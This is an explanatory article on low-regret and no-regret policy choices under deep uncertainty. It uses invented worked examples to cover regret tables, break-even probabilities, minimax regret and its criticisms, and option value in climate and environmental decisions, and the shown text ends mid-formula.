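# Low-regret and high-cost policy investments: when cheap hedges such as clean-energy research are justified under uncertainty

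## What is a low-regret decision?

A low-regret decision loses little if a feared problem turns out to be small and gains a good deal if it turns out to be large. Governments look for such decisions when they have to act before anyone knows how serious a problem will be. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, and planners now apply it to flood defence, water supply and energy systems. Public research on clean energy is a natural candidate because its budget is small next to the cost of rebuilding a national energy system, and its results would be worth most if climate change proved severe.

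For example, suppose a town council has dug up a street to replace an old storm drain, but doesn't know whether rainfall will grow much heavier over the new drain's life. It can lay a pipe of the old size, lay a wider one, or build a large storage tunnel under the district. The wider pipe costs little more because the trench is open and the crew is on site. *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), a guide from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), recommends combining measures with planned works in this way because it can save both capital and labour. The guide also reports that the Highways Agency made a similar allowance by having its engineers assume 20% more intense rainfall in their storm-water calculations.

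The figures below are invented. They give the cost of each choice in millions of pounds, counting extra building work and flood damage together.

| Choice | Cost if rain stays the same | Cost if rain grows much heavier | Regret if the same | Regret if heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-size pipe | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Wider pipe | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Storage tunnel | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

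Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the future that actually occurs. If rain grows heavier, the tunnel is the best choice at £2.0 million, so the old-size pipe, at £6.0 million, carries a regret of £4.0 million. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave the general form. In slightly simplified symbols:

R(a, s) = max I(a′, s) − I(a, s)

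Here I(a, s) is the income from act *a* when the world is in state *s*, and the maximum is over all available acts a′. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for an act that yields the highest income in that state.

The wider pipe is not the best choice in either future, but it is close to the best in both. That makes it a *low-regret option*, a measure that loses little in futures where it proves unnecessary and gains much in others. It is also a *cheap hedge*, a small expense now that reduces the loss if the problem proves severe. The two usually go together, but not always. Land for a possible reservoir is expensive, but buying it may still be low-regret if the council can resell it. The tunnel is a *high-cost commitment*, a large and mostly unrecoverable expense that is worthwhile only if the problem proves severe.

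A *no-regret option* is a measure whose benefits exceed its costs in every future considered. Clearing silted gutters might qualify if they already flood the street every winter. The name is slightly misleading, because the definition compares the measure with doing nothing, while regret is measured against the best alternative. Suppose the clearing costs £50,000 and prevents £80,000 of damage even if rainfall never changes, so that its benefits exceed its costs in every future. If the same crew could have prevented £200,000 of damage in another district for the same money, the council's regret is still £120,000.

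### Judging the policy without settling the problem

An insurer with a century of fire records faces risk, because it can put a probability on the number of houses that will burn even though it does not know which ones. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. Ignasse (2023), in *No-regret in water management decision-making*, a thesis on Dutch water policy, uses a definition from the policy analyst Robert Lempert that also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. For example, Watkiss, Hunt and Savage (2014), in *Early Value-for-Money Adaptation*, compared climate projections for Ethiopia in the 2050s and found that the models disagreed even on whether rain in the north would increase or decrease. Averaging the models would hide this disagreement, which is what a planner most needs to know about.

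A choice of policy can stay the same despite such disagreement, because much of what is uncertain affects every option equally. Leonard Savage illustrated this with a guessing game. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and pays a penalty of 8 for a wrong guess. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and collects a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and the bonus are the largest sums in the game, but no guess can change them, so they affect neither the regret nor how to play.

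The same subtraction works for the drain. Heavier rain might also ruin £50 million of crops outside the town, and hydrologists might argue for years about that figure, but the choice of pipe doesn't affect it. The loss adds 50 to every cost in the heavy-rain column, so every regret stays the same. Two experts who disagree about the climate may therefore agree about the pipe. *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty* (Wiest, Turan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to use regret in energy planning, because outside factors such as fuel prices often dominate a country's total energy costs, and its own strategy has little influence on them.

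*Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) is a broad review covering flooding, water supply, food and ecosystems. It concluded that uncertainty about the climate makes the choice hard in only a few cases, mostly urgent, long-lived and inflexible investments whose costs can't be recovered. The tunnel is one of these cases, because whether to build it depends almost entirely on how much rain will fall. The review's optimistic conclusion depends partly on its definition of "no-regrets", which differs from the definitions others use.

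### From statistics to climate policy

Savage introduced the measure in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, and developed it in *Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954. Wald's rule was to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage objected with the case of a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it breaks. A person who attends only to the worst outcome throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound. Regret also counts the waste of discarding a good ladder, so the tests can change the decision. This is why regret suits the study of hedges: it charges for needless precaution as well as for neglect. (The rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, minimax regret, grew out of the same work.)

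Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret", which he found "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that people always discover how much they lost by their mistake. Often they don't. For example, a council that lays the old-size pipe may never learn how much the wider one would have saved.

The phrase "no regrets" entered climate policy in the early 1990s, when governments were arguing over whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions before they knew how the climate would respond. The Rio Declaration of 1992 held that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction, and *A No-Regrets Framework for Sustainable Individual and Collective Flood Preparedness Under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the spread of the no-regrets approach to that period. The term meant measures, such as better energy efficiency, that cut emissions and saved enough money to pay for themselves even if warming proved harmless.

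Planners adapting to climate change then borrowed the term for measures like leak repair and flood warnings, which changed its meaning. Siedenburg (2012), in *No Regrets Options*, notes that the literatures on cutting emissions and on adaptation still use it differently. An efficient boiler lowers fuel bills, and a household can read the savings off a meter, whereas the return on a flood warning is the damage it prevents, which depends on floods that may not come.

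Energy modellers have recently gone back to the mathematical sense of regret. Wiest and colleagues simulated Switzerland's path to net-zero emissions in 1,000 scenarios. For each scenario, they measured a strategy's regret as how much more it cost than the cheapest path.

### Definitions that disagree

There is no single accepted definition. For no-regret measures, UKCIP requires net benefits whatever the extent of future climate change. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a Scottish briefing, adds that there must be no hard trade-offs with other policy aims. Ranger and colleagues add a different condition, that the measure must not limit flexibility to cope with later change. They describe their definition as narrower than some others, but it is looser in one respect, because it requires only benefits rather than net benefits in every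 climate scenario. They warn in a footnote that a measure may still have costs and trade-offs with other investments, so it could meet their definition and lose money. It is easier to find plenty of no-regrets options under this definition than under UKCIP's.

"Low-regret" is even harder to define. Watkiss and colleagues say it has no agreed definition and list several in use. Some writers mean a no-regret measure with hidden costs. Others mean one that is probably worth doing in today's climate and would also help later, or one with low costs now and high benefits if the climate changes. Others use the term for anything robust or flexible. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* defines a low-regret option only by its downside, as one that costs so little that nobody would much mind having paid for it needlessly. Coastal Wiki's definition also requires low costs, but compares them with potentially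 large benefits, which need not exceed the costs in every plausible future.

UKCIP lists leak repair and avoiding flood plains as no-regrets measures, as do Ranger and colleagues. Whether other measures qualify depends on how each source words its test.

| Measure | Benefits exceed costs in every future | Little lost if unneeded | Some benefit in every future, and later options stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
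| Repairing leaking water mains | Yes | Only if the programme is small | Yes |
| Wider drain in an open trench | No: the extra width may never fill | Yes | Only if today's storms already overfill the old size |
| No new building on flood plains | Yes, if other land is nearly as good | Depends on the homes forgone | Yes, even at the cost of some housing |
| Sea wall built for an extreme rise in sea level | No | No | No |

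Everyone rejects the sea wall and nearly everyone accepts the leak repair, so the definitions matter most for measures in between, such as the wider drain. The drain is close to a model case of sensible precaution, but a ministry would refuse it if it funded only measures that are worthwhile in every future. If cheapness were the only test, the ministry would approve the drain, but also cheap measures that do no good in any future. UKCIP classifies the flood-plain rule both ways in one document. It lists avoiding building on flood plains as no-regrets and, on the next page, restricting development in flood-prone areas as low-regrets.

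The two-sided definition, under which a decision loses little if the problem is small and gains much if it is large, avoids both mistakes but leaves out flexibility. Flexibility is probably best judged separately, as *Degrees of Change* does, because a very cheap measure can still create lock-in, where earlier choices make a better alternative too costly to switch to.

*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) defines "low" precisely by setting a ceiling on worst-case regret and counting every plan beneath it as low-regret. Someone still has to choose the ceiling, and that choice affects which plans qualify. In the council's case, only the wider pipe would qualify with a ceiling of £0.5 million, but the tunnel would too if the ceiling were £2 million.

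Part of the disagreement is about values, and better wording will not remove it. Ignasse asked 29 Dutch water specialists to rank 29 statements about no-regret measures, then grouped those with similar rankings. One group of ten trusted good engineering and wide safety margins, and did not think a well-designed measure had to be adaptable. A second group, of eleven, wanted measures that could change over time and that shared costs and benefits fairly. The remaining eight saw no-regret measures as small, short-term steps and thought fairness was too subjective to be part of the test. The three groups explained only half of the variation in the rankings, so individual views were more mixed than these summaries.

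### What counts as cheap

Laying the pipe has costs beyond its price. Someone has to redesign the junctions and perhaps reopen the contract. The street may stay closed for longer, which would hurt its shops. Councillors have to defend spending on rain that has not fallen, and the £100,000 can't be spent on another street. If a new tender and the delay added £400,000, the regret in the unchanged future would rise from £0.1 million to £0.5 million, and the pipe would no longer be so obviously cheap.

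Costs like these help to explain why measures that seem to pay for themselves often go unused. Watkiss and colleagues describe farming methods that protect soil and yields against a changing climate. These methods look profitable, but many take some land out of production or need extra labour at the start, and farmers may lack credit or hesitate to try an unfamiliar technique. For households, *A No-Regrets Framework for Sustainable Individual and Collective Flood Preparedness Under Uncertainty* treats ease of implementation as a separate criterion from cost-effectiveness. An easy action requires no special materials, effort or knowledge. The framework classes an action as no-regrets if it meets all the criteria and low-regrets if it misses one or two. Even a costly measure can therefore count as low-regrets if it prevents enough damage.

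Much of the adaptation literature leaves out these costs. In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney collected 108 documents from 2003 to 2012 that used "no regrets" or similar language. They judged that 71 endorsed the approach and only 3 criticised it. They object that people who use the label treat forgone alternatives and harm to third parties as acceptable, or as somehow offset, and assume that those affected agree. The label is also vague about whose regret counts. In the council's case, taxpayers across the town pay for the wider pipe, households at the bottom of the hill get most of the protection, and shopkeepers on the closed street lose trade even if the rain never comes.

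## How likely must a problem be before a cheap hedge is worth buying?

Even a cheap measure costs something, so before paying for one, a government needs some idea of how likely the problem is to be severe. Usually it only needs to know whether that likelihood is above the *break-even probability*, the point beyond which the measure pays for itself on average.

Suppose a country faces an environmental problem that will turn out to be either small or large. The government can do nothing, pay for research into cheaper remedies, or start a full programme of protection immediately. The figures are invented and in billions of pounds. Total cost is the government's spending plus any remaining damage.

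| Choice | Spending | Damage, small / large problem | Total cost, small / large problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 / 400 | 10 / 400 |
| Research alone | 5 | 10 / 340 | 15 / 345 |
| Full programme | 95 | 10 / 105 | 105 / 200 |

If the problem is small, neither measure reduces the damage, so the money is wasted. If the problem is large, the research prevents damage worth twelve times its cost, but most of the damage still occurs. The full programme prevents about three quarters of the damage.

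Decision theorists call a table like this a state-consequence matrix. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that formal decision rules start from a finished matrix, so someone must first choose which options to include as rows and which futures as columns. Here "large" covers many different futures, and 400 is at best an average of them.

### The break-even probability

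Let p be the chance that the problem is large. Research adds 5 to the bill in either future and removes 60 of damage if the problem is large. On average it pays when 60p is greater than 5, which means when p is above about 8%. Moving from research to the full programme costs another 90 and removes another 235 of damage, so that step pays only when p is above about 38%. In general:

break-even probability = extra cost ÷ gain if the problem is large

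The gain here is the reduction in damage before subtracting the cost of the measure. If the problem is large, research lowers total costs by only 55 (400 less 345), so anyone working from those totals has to add back the 5 spent on research before dividing.

On these figures, the government should do nothing if the chance of the problem is below 8%, fund research between 8% and 38%, and start the full programme above 38%. A minister who compared only the full programme with doing nothing would launch the programme at 35%, because it costs less on average than doing nothing at any chance above 32%. But at 35%, research alone would cost less on average than either.

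Weather forecasters use the same formula to decide when a warning is worth acting on. In their *cost-loss model*, protecting a crop from frost costs C whether or not the frost comes, and frost causes a loss of L if the crop is unprotected. The grower should protect the crop if the chance of frost is above C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses the model to introduce the value of forecasts, but warns that it has obvious limitations. The model also suits growers better than governments, because a grower makes the choice many times each winter and ends up paying close to the average, whereas a country may face a given environmental problem only once.

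American regulators use break-even reasoning when they can't put a value on an important benefit. In Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, the White House budget office tells agencies to ask how small the benefit could be before a rule stopped being worth its cost. That advice is in the 2003 edition, which is in force again because the office rescinded its 2023 replacement in February 2025 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*).

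A threshold is useful mainly because it lets people agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. An adviser who puts the chance of a large problem at 12% and another who puts it at 35% would both fund the research. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if one of them estimated the chance at below 8% or above 38%.

The benefit of research may be harder to estimate than the chance of a large problem. The benefit of 60 might be an average of a 30% chance of a discovery that removes 200 of damage and a 70% chance of finding nothing useful. If the chance of a large problem is 20%, the research is still worth its cost if its chance of success is above 12.5%, so a cheap hedge can be worth buying even when it will probably fail.

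These averages give a lost pound the same weight in both futures. If a large problem left the country much poorer, each pound lost then would hurt more. Giving every pound in that future double weight would lower the threshold to about 4% for research and about 24% for the full programme.

### What a better forecast is worth

The *value of information* is how much someone gains, on average, by learning a fact before deciding. Suppose the chance of a large problem is 20%. Doing nothing then costs 88 on average, research 81 and the full programme 124, so the government funds research.

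Suppose a perfect forecaster can tell the government whether the problem will be small or large. If the government can only do nothing or fund research, it does nothing when the problem is small, at a cost of 10, and funds research when it is large, at a cost of 345. The average cost is 77, so the forecast is worth 4. If the government can also start the full programme when the forecaster predicts a large problem, the average cost falls to 48 and the forecast is worth 33.

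A forecast is worth 4 in the first case and 33 in the second because it can prevent more mistakes in the second. In the first, the government would have funded research anyway, so the forecast saves it only the 5 when the problem is small, which happens four times in five and averages 4. In the second, the forecast also saves it 145 when the problem is large and research is too little, which happens one time in five and adds an average of 29. The total, 33, is the average regret of choosing research. In general, perfect foresight is worth exactly the average regret of the best choice made without it.

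Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether the problem will turn out to be large or small. If it predicts a large problem, the chance of a large problem rises from 20% to 50%. If it predicts a small one, that chance falls to about 6%. Either result moves the chance across a threshold and changes what the government should do, but the gain is much smaller than with perfect foresight.

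| Value of a forecast | Choosing between nothing and research | Choosing among all three |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast, 20% chance of a large problem | 4 | 33 |
| Forecast right 80% of the time, 20% chance | 1 | 10 |
| Perfect forecast, at the chance where it is worth most | 4.6 | 59 |

A forecast is most valuable when the odds make buying the hedge and skipping it equally good choices. This break-even probability is 8% in the first column and 38% in the second. The same is true in the cost-loss model. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes that a forecast's value peaks where the ratio of cost to loss equals the event's long-run frequency.

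The cheap decision therefore needs less forecasting. If the 80% study cost 6, it would be a waste of money for a government deciding only whether to spend 5 on research, because even a perfect forecast could never be worth that much. For a government that might start the full programme, it would be a good buy. (Whether to hold the programme back until the study reports is a further question, since damage may build up in the meantime.)

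### Choosing without a probability

All of this requires an estimate of p, which may not be available under deep uncertainty. Wald's worst-case rule and minimax regret don't require one. Under Wald's rule, the best option is the one with the lowest figure under "highest cost" in the table below. Under minimax regret, it is the one with the lowest figure under "largest regret".

| Choice | Regret, small / large problem | Largest regret | Highest cost | Average cost at 20% |
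|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 / 200 | 200 | 400 | 88 |
| Research alone | 5 / 145 | 145 | 345 | **81** |
| Full programme | 95 / 0 | **95** | **200** | 124 |

Both rules favour the full programme, even though it is the most expensive choice on average when the problem has a 20% chance of occurring. This may surprise readers who expect minimax regret to favour cheap hedges. Research limits the regret of overreacting to 5, but it only reduces the regret of doing too little from 200 to 145. If the full programme were impossible, minimax regret would clearly favour research, because its largest regret would be 5, against 55 for doing nothing.

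The two rules don't always agree. Suppose the choice is between doing nothing and a full programme that reduces the cost of a large problem only to 395. The worst-case rule still favours the programme, spending 95 if the problem is small to save 5 if it is large. Minimax regret favours doing nothing. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason to prefer minimax regret, because a disaster that no policy can do much about shouldn't decide the policy. They also tried both rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule led to an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret to 0.329, close to the best possible average of 0.325. However, a rule that ignores probabilities is likely to do better in a test like this, where the futures are equally likely.

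Minimax regret also favours the full programme partly because the table has no option that costs between 5 and 95. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) studies planners who can give different treatments to people who look alike on paper. A planner who follows minimax regret will then give each treatment to some of them. In the invented country, suppose research is not an option but the government can build the programme separately in each of ten identical regions. Building in seven would leave a regret of 66.5 if the problem is small and 60 if it is large, so the largest regret falls from 95 under the full programme to 66.5. Partial action limits both kinds of regret here, but it still costs far more than a cheap hedge.

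### Does it make sense to ignore the odds?

The minimax-regret choice is the same whether the chance of a large problem is 1% or 90%. At 1%, the full programme would cost 106 on average, while doing nothing would cost 14. Few people who believed the chance was 1% would defend spending the difference.

Political scientists argued over this question in the 1970s. The chance that one vote will decide a national election is so small that, on average, voting isn't worth the trouble. Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974), in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, showed that minimax regret still favors voting under quite general conditions, since a wasted trip to the polls is a small regret next to losing by a single vote. *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* (1975) explains that the rule appealed to them because a voter who uses it doesn't have to estimate probabilities.

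Beck (1975), in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret*, replied that voters know the probability is minuscule, even if they can't calculate it, and that following the rule means ignoring that knowledge. The economist Gordon Tullock also objected to the rule. Most states let voters write in a name, and Tullock's favourite candidate for president was himself. By the rule's logic, he should always vote and write in his own name, and so should everyone else who would like to be president.

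Defenders of minimax regret reply that the rule is meant for people who have no credible probability to use. On this view, Beck and Tullock are right about voters, who do have one, but a planner facing disputed climate models has none. Manski argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every future considered, and that this is desirable when nobody can say which future is likelier. The argument is strongest when some option has a small maximum regret. In the invented example, the lowest maximum regret of any option is 95, nearly half the cost of the best response to a large problem.

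DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to global emissions. Economists disagree, partly for ethical reasons, about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs. The researchers combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to make 42 possible states of the world. They then compared 43 policies: the best one for each state, and doing nothing. In all nine versions of the calculation, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a discount rate of 2%, and in seven of the nine it kept peak warming below 2°C. They suggest that people with incompatible values might accept such a policy because it limits how wrong the choice can be from anyone's point of view.

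Much of this result probably depends on the lowest discount rate in the list, 1%, which they used as a stand-in for zero because their equations have no solution at zero. In one of their illustrations, with a discount rate of 5%, climate change costs 0.8% of discounted future world output if nobody cuts emissions and 0.5% under the best policy. At 1%, the figures are 42% and 3.5%. Regret is therefore far larger at the low end of the range, which favours policies designed for low rates.

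Anderson and Zachary found the same dependence on extremes in a real decision. In 2015 National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and priced each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, so buying too little or too much led to regret. It considered 19 scenarios, of which five were central and 14 were variations such as a harsher winter. The result was 47.8 gigawatts, and using only the two most extreme scenarios gave exactly the same figure.

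When planners choose a single quantity and the costs are well behaved, at most two scenarios determine the answer. Although National Grid's planners didn't have to assign probabilities, they had to decide which scenarios were too extreme to include, and that is hard without some view of what is likely. A government-appointed panel of experts was still worried about this in 2021.

A compromise is to use whatever the experts can agree on. Suppose they agree only that the chance of a large problem is between 5% and 50%. The government can calculate each option's average regret at every chance in that range, then choose the option whose highest average regret is lowest. The highest average regret is 100 for doing nothing, 90 for the full programme and 75 for research, so the government would choose research. Anderson and Zachary recommend a method of this kind, in which planners need only agree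 that an extreme scenario is less likely than the central scenario it is a variation of.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives each probability estimate a weight. For example, one adviser might put the chance at 5% and another at 70%. If the government trusts them equally, the full programme has the smallest worst average regret, at 90 against 103 for research. If it gives the second adviser half the weight of the first, the figure for research falls to about 52 and research becomes the better choice. So quite rough information about the odds can be enough to restore the case for the cheap hedge, but some information is necessary.

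### Options that nobody wants

The other standard objection is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose an industry that contributes to the problem proposes to expand. Its plan would earn the country 50 if the problem is small and cost 900 if it is large.

| Choice | Total cost, small / large | Regret before the proposal | Regret after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 / 400 | 0 / 200 | 60 / 200 |
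| Research alone | 15 / 345 | 5 / 145 | 65 / **145** |
| Full programme | 105 / 200 | **95** / 0 | 155 / 0 |
| Expand the industry | −50 / 900 | | 0 / 700 |

The proposal is a bad choice under all three rules (at a 20% chance of a large problem, it costs 140 on average). But if the problem is small, it beats the previous best option by 60, which adds 60 to every other option's regret in that future. The full programme's largest regret rises from 95 to 155, while research's stays at 145 because it occurs in the large-problem future. Minimax regret now favours research over the full programme, although neither option has changed.

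Decision theorists say that the rule violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) recounts that the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954, because he felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest.

The fault has practical consequences. Anderson and Zachary prove that if one option is cheaper than all the others in some future, someone can always invent a further option that makes the first option the minimax-regret choice. A firm bidding for a public contract might therefore submit a bid it doesn't expect to win in order to change which other bid wins. This is plausible because National Grid has used minimax regret each year to decide which transmission network reinforcements should go ahead.

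Their paper also has an example that applies to governments considering several hedges. Each of two identical projects causes a loss of 3 in one future if it goes ahead and a loss of 4 in the other if it doesn't, and no loss otherwise. Two departments that each judge one project will both approve, since a regret of 3 is better than a regret of 4. A finance ministry that judges the projects together finds that doing neither risks a regret of 8, doing both risks 6 and doing just one risks 4, so it approves only one. The decision depends on whether one body judges both projects, even though the projects don't affect each other.

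Pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle. Suppose plan A costs 0, 1 and 3 in three possible futures, plan B costs 1, 3 and 0, and plan C costs 3, 0 and 1. Minimax regret ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C. A committee that eliminated plans two at a time could choose any of them, depending on the order of the votes.

Manski defends the rule by noting that Chernoff gave no argument beyond the feeling that the influence was unreasonable, and that the economist Amartya Sen later denied that an axiom of this kind can settle the matter without looking at the context. Manski thinks what matters is whether breaking the axiom makes anyone worse off. When minimax regret gives a single answer, that answer is never *dominated*, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. But this is only weak support for the rule, because doing nothing, research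 and the full programme are all undominated.

A better answer is that the extra option isn't really irrelevant. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases minimax regret on a weaker axiom, under which a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The industry's plan can change the choice only because it would have been the best option if the problem had stayed small, so someone who cares about missed opportunities has a reason to consider it. The weaker axiom also rules out the crudest manipulation, because adding an option that wouldn't be the best in any future can't affect which of the others is chosen.

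I would not rely on this where the bidders can choose what to put on the list, though.

A firm that understands the rule can design a bid that does best in one unlikely future and very badly in the rest. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each future instead of the best one, because a single extreme bid has less effect on a median. In the invented example, this method favours research both before and after the industry's proposal is added. But that is largely because research is the middle option on the list, and a lobbyist could change which option is in the middle by adding several mild proposals.

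Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that combines regrets in a smooth and consistent way and is unaffected by irrelevant options amounts to minimising average cost for some set of probabilities. A government that wants to rule out the influence of irrelevant options completely therefore has to say, at least roughly, how likely it thinks a large problem is.

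## When is it better to wait for more information?

So far, the government has had to make a single, final choice. Real governments can often postpone part of a decision and may know more when they return to it. Whether waiting is better depends on what they are likely to learn in the meantime and which mistakes they could still undo.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for natural land that nobody can restore once a developer has cleared it. The OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, simplifies their model to one forest and two periods in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains anything very valuable, such as useful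 genetic material, but the owner will find out before the second period.

In the OECD's figures, keeping the forest for both periods yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farmland yields 140. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately yields 200.

| Plan | Yield if the forest proves valuable | Yield if it doesn't | Average |
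|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Keep it for now and decide later | 320 | 140 | 230 |

A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it permanently, and favors clearing it. It leaves out the best plan, which is to keep the forest for now and clear it later only if it turns out to be worth little. Being able to postpone the decision is worth 30, the difference between 230 and 200, but only if the owner learns more about the forest's value by the second period. Otherwise, the owner would do best to clear the forest immediately.

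Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value in this form, with slightly simplified symbols:

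option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

Here θ is the unknown fact, B(0, θ) is the later benefit if the land stays wild, B(1, θ) is the later benefit if someone develops it, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The expression before the minus sign is the average benefit from choosing after learning θ, and the expression after it is the best average benefit from choosing before learning it. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns θ can ignore it.

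For the forest, this formula gives 40 (230 minus 190), which is more than the 30 above. The formula measures what the information is worth to an owner who has already decided not to clear the forest now. The OECD prefers to measure the gain over the best plan available without waiting, which here is to clear the forest now and is worth 200.

### A higher bar for money that can't be recovered

The same reasoning applies to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later developed this into a general theory of *real options*, which treats a chance to invest like a financial option, the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that invests gives up its option, and the lost value of that option is part of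 the cost of investing.

Suppose a factory costs £100 million and has no resale value. It will earn £10 million this year and then either £15 million or £5 million a year for ever, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, its expected earnings are worth £110 million today, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the firm could wait a year, see which way earnings go and build only if they rise. That plan is worth about £29.5 million today, compared with £10 million for building now, even though the firm loses the first year's income.

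Building the factory immediately would be better only if it cost less than about £64 million. At that cost, its expected earnings would be worth 1.7 times what was spent. An ordinary test requires only that expected earnings exceed the cost, but when the expense is unrecoverable and waiting brings knowledge, they have to exceed it by a larger margin.

Fisher argues that option value in environmental economics is formally equivalent to option value in investment theory, which would let environmental economists use the much larger set of results from finance. The OECD cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that the two are distinct but related.

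There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. But in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

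### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Acting early on climate change and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. An electricity company that scraps a coal plant early can't get its money back if warming turns out to be harmless. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that keeps burning coal can't easily take back its emissions if warming turns out to be severe. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the lasting damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit", the counterpart to the action's sunk cost. Ignoring the sunk cost biases a cost-benefit analysis towards acting now, while ignoring the sunk benefit biases it towards waiting.

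Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, uses an example to show that either waiting or acting now can be better. A country can spend 6% of its GDP (its yearly output) to cut emissions by 80%, and it will face the same choice again in 40 years. The example assumes that carbon dioxide is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and that the country will know which by then. If carbon dioxide is harmful, the country will cut emissions then, whatever it did earlier.

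If half of today's emissions leave the atmosphere within the 40 years, cutting now reduces the loss in the harmful case from 17% of GDP to 8%. An even chance of saving 9% is worth 4.5% of GDP, less than the 6% that cutting now costs, so the country should wait. If none of the emissions leave, cutting now reduces the loss from 26.5% to 11%. That saving is worth nearly 8% on average, more than the cost, so the country should cut now.

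Pindyck estimates that about 0.35% of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere actually dissipates each year, or roughly 13% over 40 years. With that figure, an immediate cut in the example is worth about 7% of GDP, so cutting now is better than waiting. Pindyck made up the damage and cost figures, so the example doesn't support any real policy. It also doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because in both versions a country that expected to learn nothing would make the same choice today.

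Theorists have tried to isolate that effect by comparing the best policies when people expect to learn and when they don't. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains that a government that expects to learn might emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. According to Pindyck's 1998 summary, Kolstad found that if the pollutant is permanent and no spending is sunk, faster learning lowers the best initial level of emissions. If some spending is sunk, faster learning could raise or lower that level.

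In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty and learning to an existing model of climate costs. For most of the values they tried, the best policy cut emissions less at first if better information was coming. They thought the opposite view was common among policy advisers, that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more now. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the known mathematical conditions for that conclusion.

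Even with a gas that lasts for centuries, a future government that learns bad news can compensate for past emissions by emitting less from then on. It is unable to compensate fully only if it would want to emit less than zero. The result also concerns the size of the first cut, so a government that should cut emissions less than it otherwise would may still need to cut them.

Pindyck's 1998 model gives a formula for how much higher the bar should be. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably from year to year, and the government can end emissions permanently by paying a sunk cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would have it act once the harm reached a certain level. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no expected trend:

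γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

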